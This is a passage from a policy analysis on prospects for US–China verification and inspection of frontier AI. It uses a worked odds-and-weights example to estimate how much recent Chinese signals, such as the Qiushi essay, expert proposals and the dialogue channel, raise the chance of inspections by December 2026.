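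Still, the administration has become more willing to control its own companies than these remarks imply. It kept Anthropic's most advanced models off the market for weeks in the summer, and the Center for American Progress describes a secret licensing system for frontier models. Some companies want checks too. Anthropic has said it would welcome a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing". The companies' support would matter because they could sue or lobby Congress, whereas missile factories worked for the government and had little choice about Soviet inspectors.

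Bessent's argument against a pause has a counterpart in China, where state media portray American calls for a slowdown as a trick. Verification is meant to solve this distrust, but someone would have to propose it first. For now Washington looks about as unready as Beijing. It might accept checks without entry (level 4), and after a serious accident it might let inspectors count chips at commercial data centres, but it would probably refuse them entry to the leading laboratories. China's preferences are similar, which could make a modest agreement easier to reach and an ambitious one harder.

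### A worked example

Suppose, purely for illustration, that an observer thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that China will accept inspections within five years. The odds are then 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. To take account of a signal, the observer multiplies the first number in the odds by the signal's weight.

1. China publishes an official text that calls for verification of AI, with a weight of 3. The odds become 3 to 19, and the chance is 3 divided by 22, or about 14 per cent.
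2. China then allows a pilot visit to one data centre, with a weight of 6. The odds become 18 to 19, and the chance is 18 divided by 37, or about 49 per cent.

The second calculation treats the pilot visit as independent of Beijing's public call for verification, which it may not be. A weight of 6 could mean that Beijing would hold a pilot in 60 per cent of cases where a turn follows and 10 per cent of cases where it does not. But once Beijing has publicly called for verification, it has a reason to arrange one visit for publicity even if it plans nothing more. If that raises the 10 per cent to 30, the pilot's weight falls to 60 divided by 30, or 2. The odds are then 6 to 19, and the chance of a turn is 24 per cent.

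A single decision in Beijing can produce a speech, a journal article, a new delegation and a conference within a few weeks. Anyone adding up hopeful news about China and AI therefore has to judge repeatedly how much the signals overlap, and one such judgement can halve the answer.

### What the evidence added up to by December 2026

None of the ten signals has fully appeared. Several weaker developments have, and they can be roughly weighed by the same method.

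| Development | Weight | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An AI dialogue, and an incident channel that nobody is known to have tested | 1.2 | Both are useful to governments that want no inspectors |
| The *Qiushi* essay on AI and human survival | 1.3 | An unusually authoritative warning, but it defends each state's right to govern AI in its own way |
| Proposals for verification from Chinese experts | 1.1 | No official has taken them up |
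| No public sign of the November round | 0.9 | Officials may have met quietly or simply run late |
| Hostility to a slowdown, and mutual suspicion of each other's models | 0.9 | Partly an answer to American attacks |
| No official Chinese text on verifying AI | 1 | Nobody has made an offer |

Multiplying these weights gives about 1.4, which raises a starting probability of 5 per cent to about 7 per cent (odds of 1.4 to 19). But the hopeful developments overlap, since all of them partly reflect the same growing worry about AI in Beijing. If their combined weight is 1.4, rather than the 1.7 given by multiplying their individual weights, the probability is about 6 per cent. China's progress since May has therefore barely changed the outlook for inspections, though it looks dramatic compared with the earlier silence.

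The starting estimate matters much more. With the larger total of 1.4, an observer who started at 2 per cent would now be just under 3 per cent, and one who started at 10 per cent would be at about 13. The next round of the dialogue should provide the first easy test of whether anything is moving. If engineers attend, the two governments agree on which incidents require a warning, and both publish the same account of the meeting, the incident channel and the delegation list would each get their weight of 1.5.
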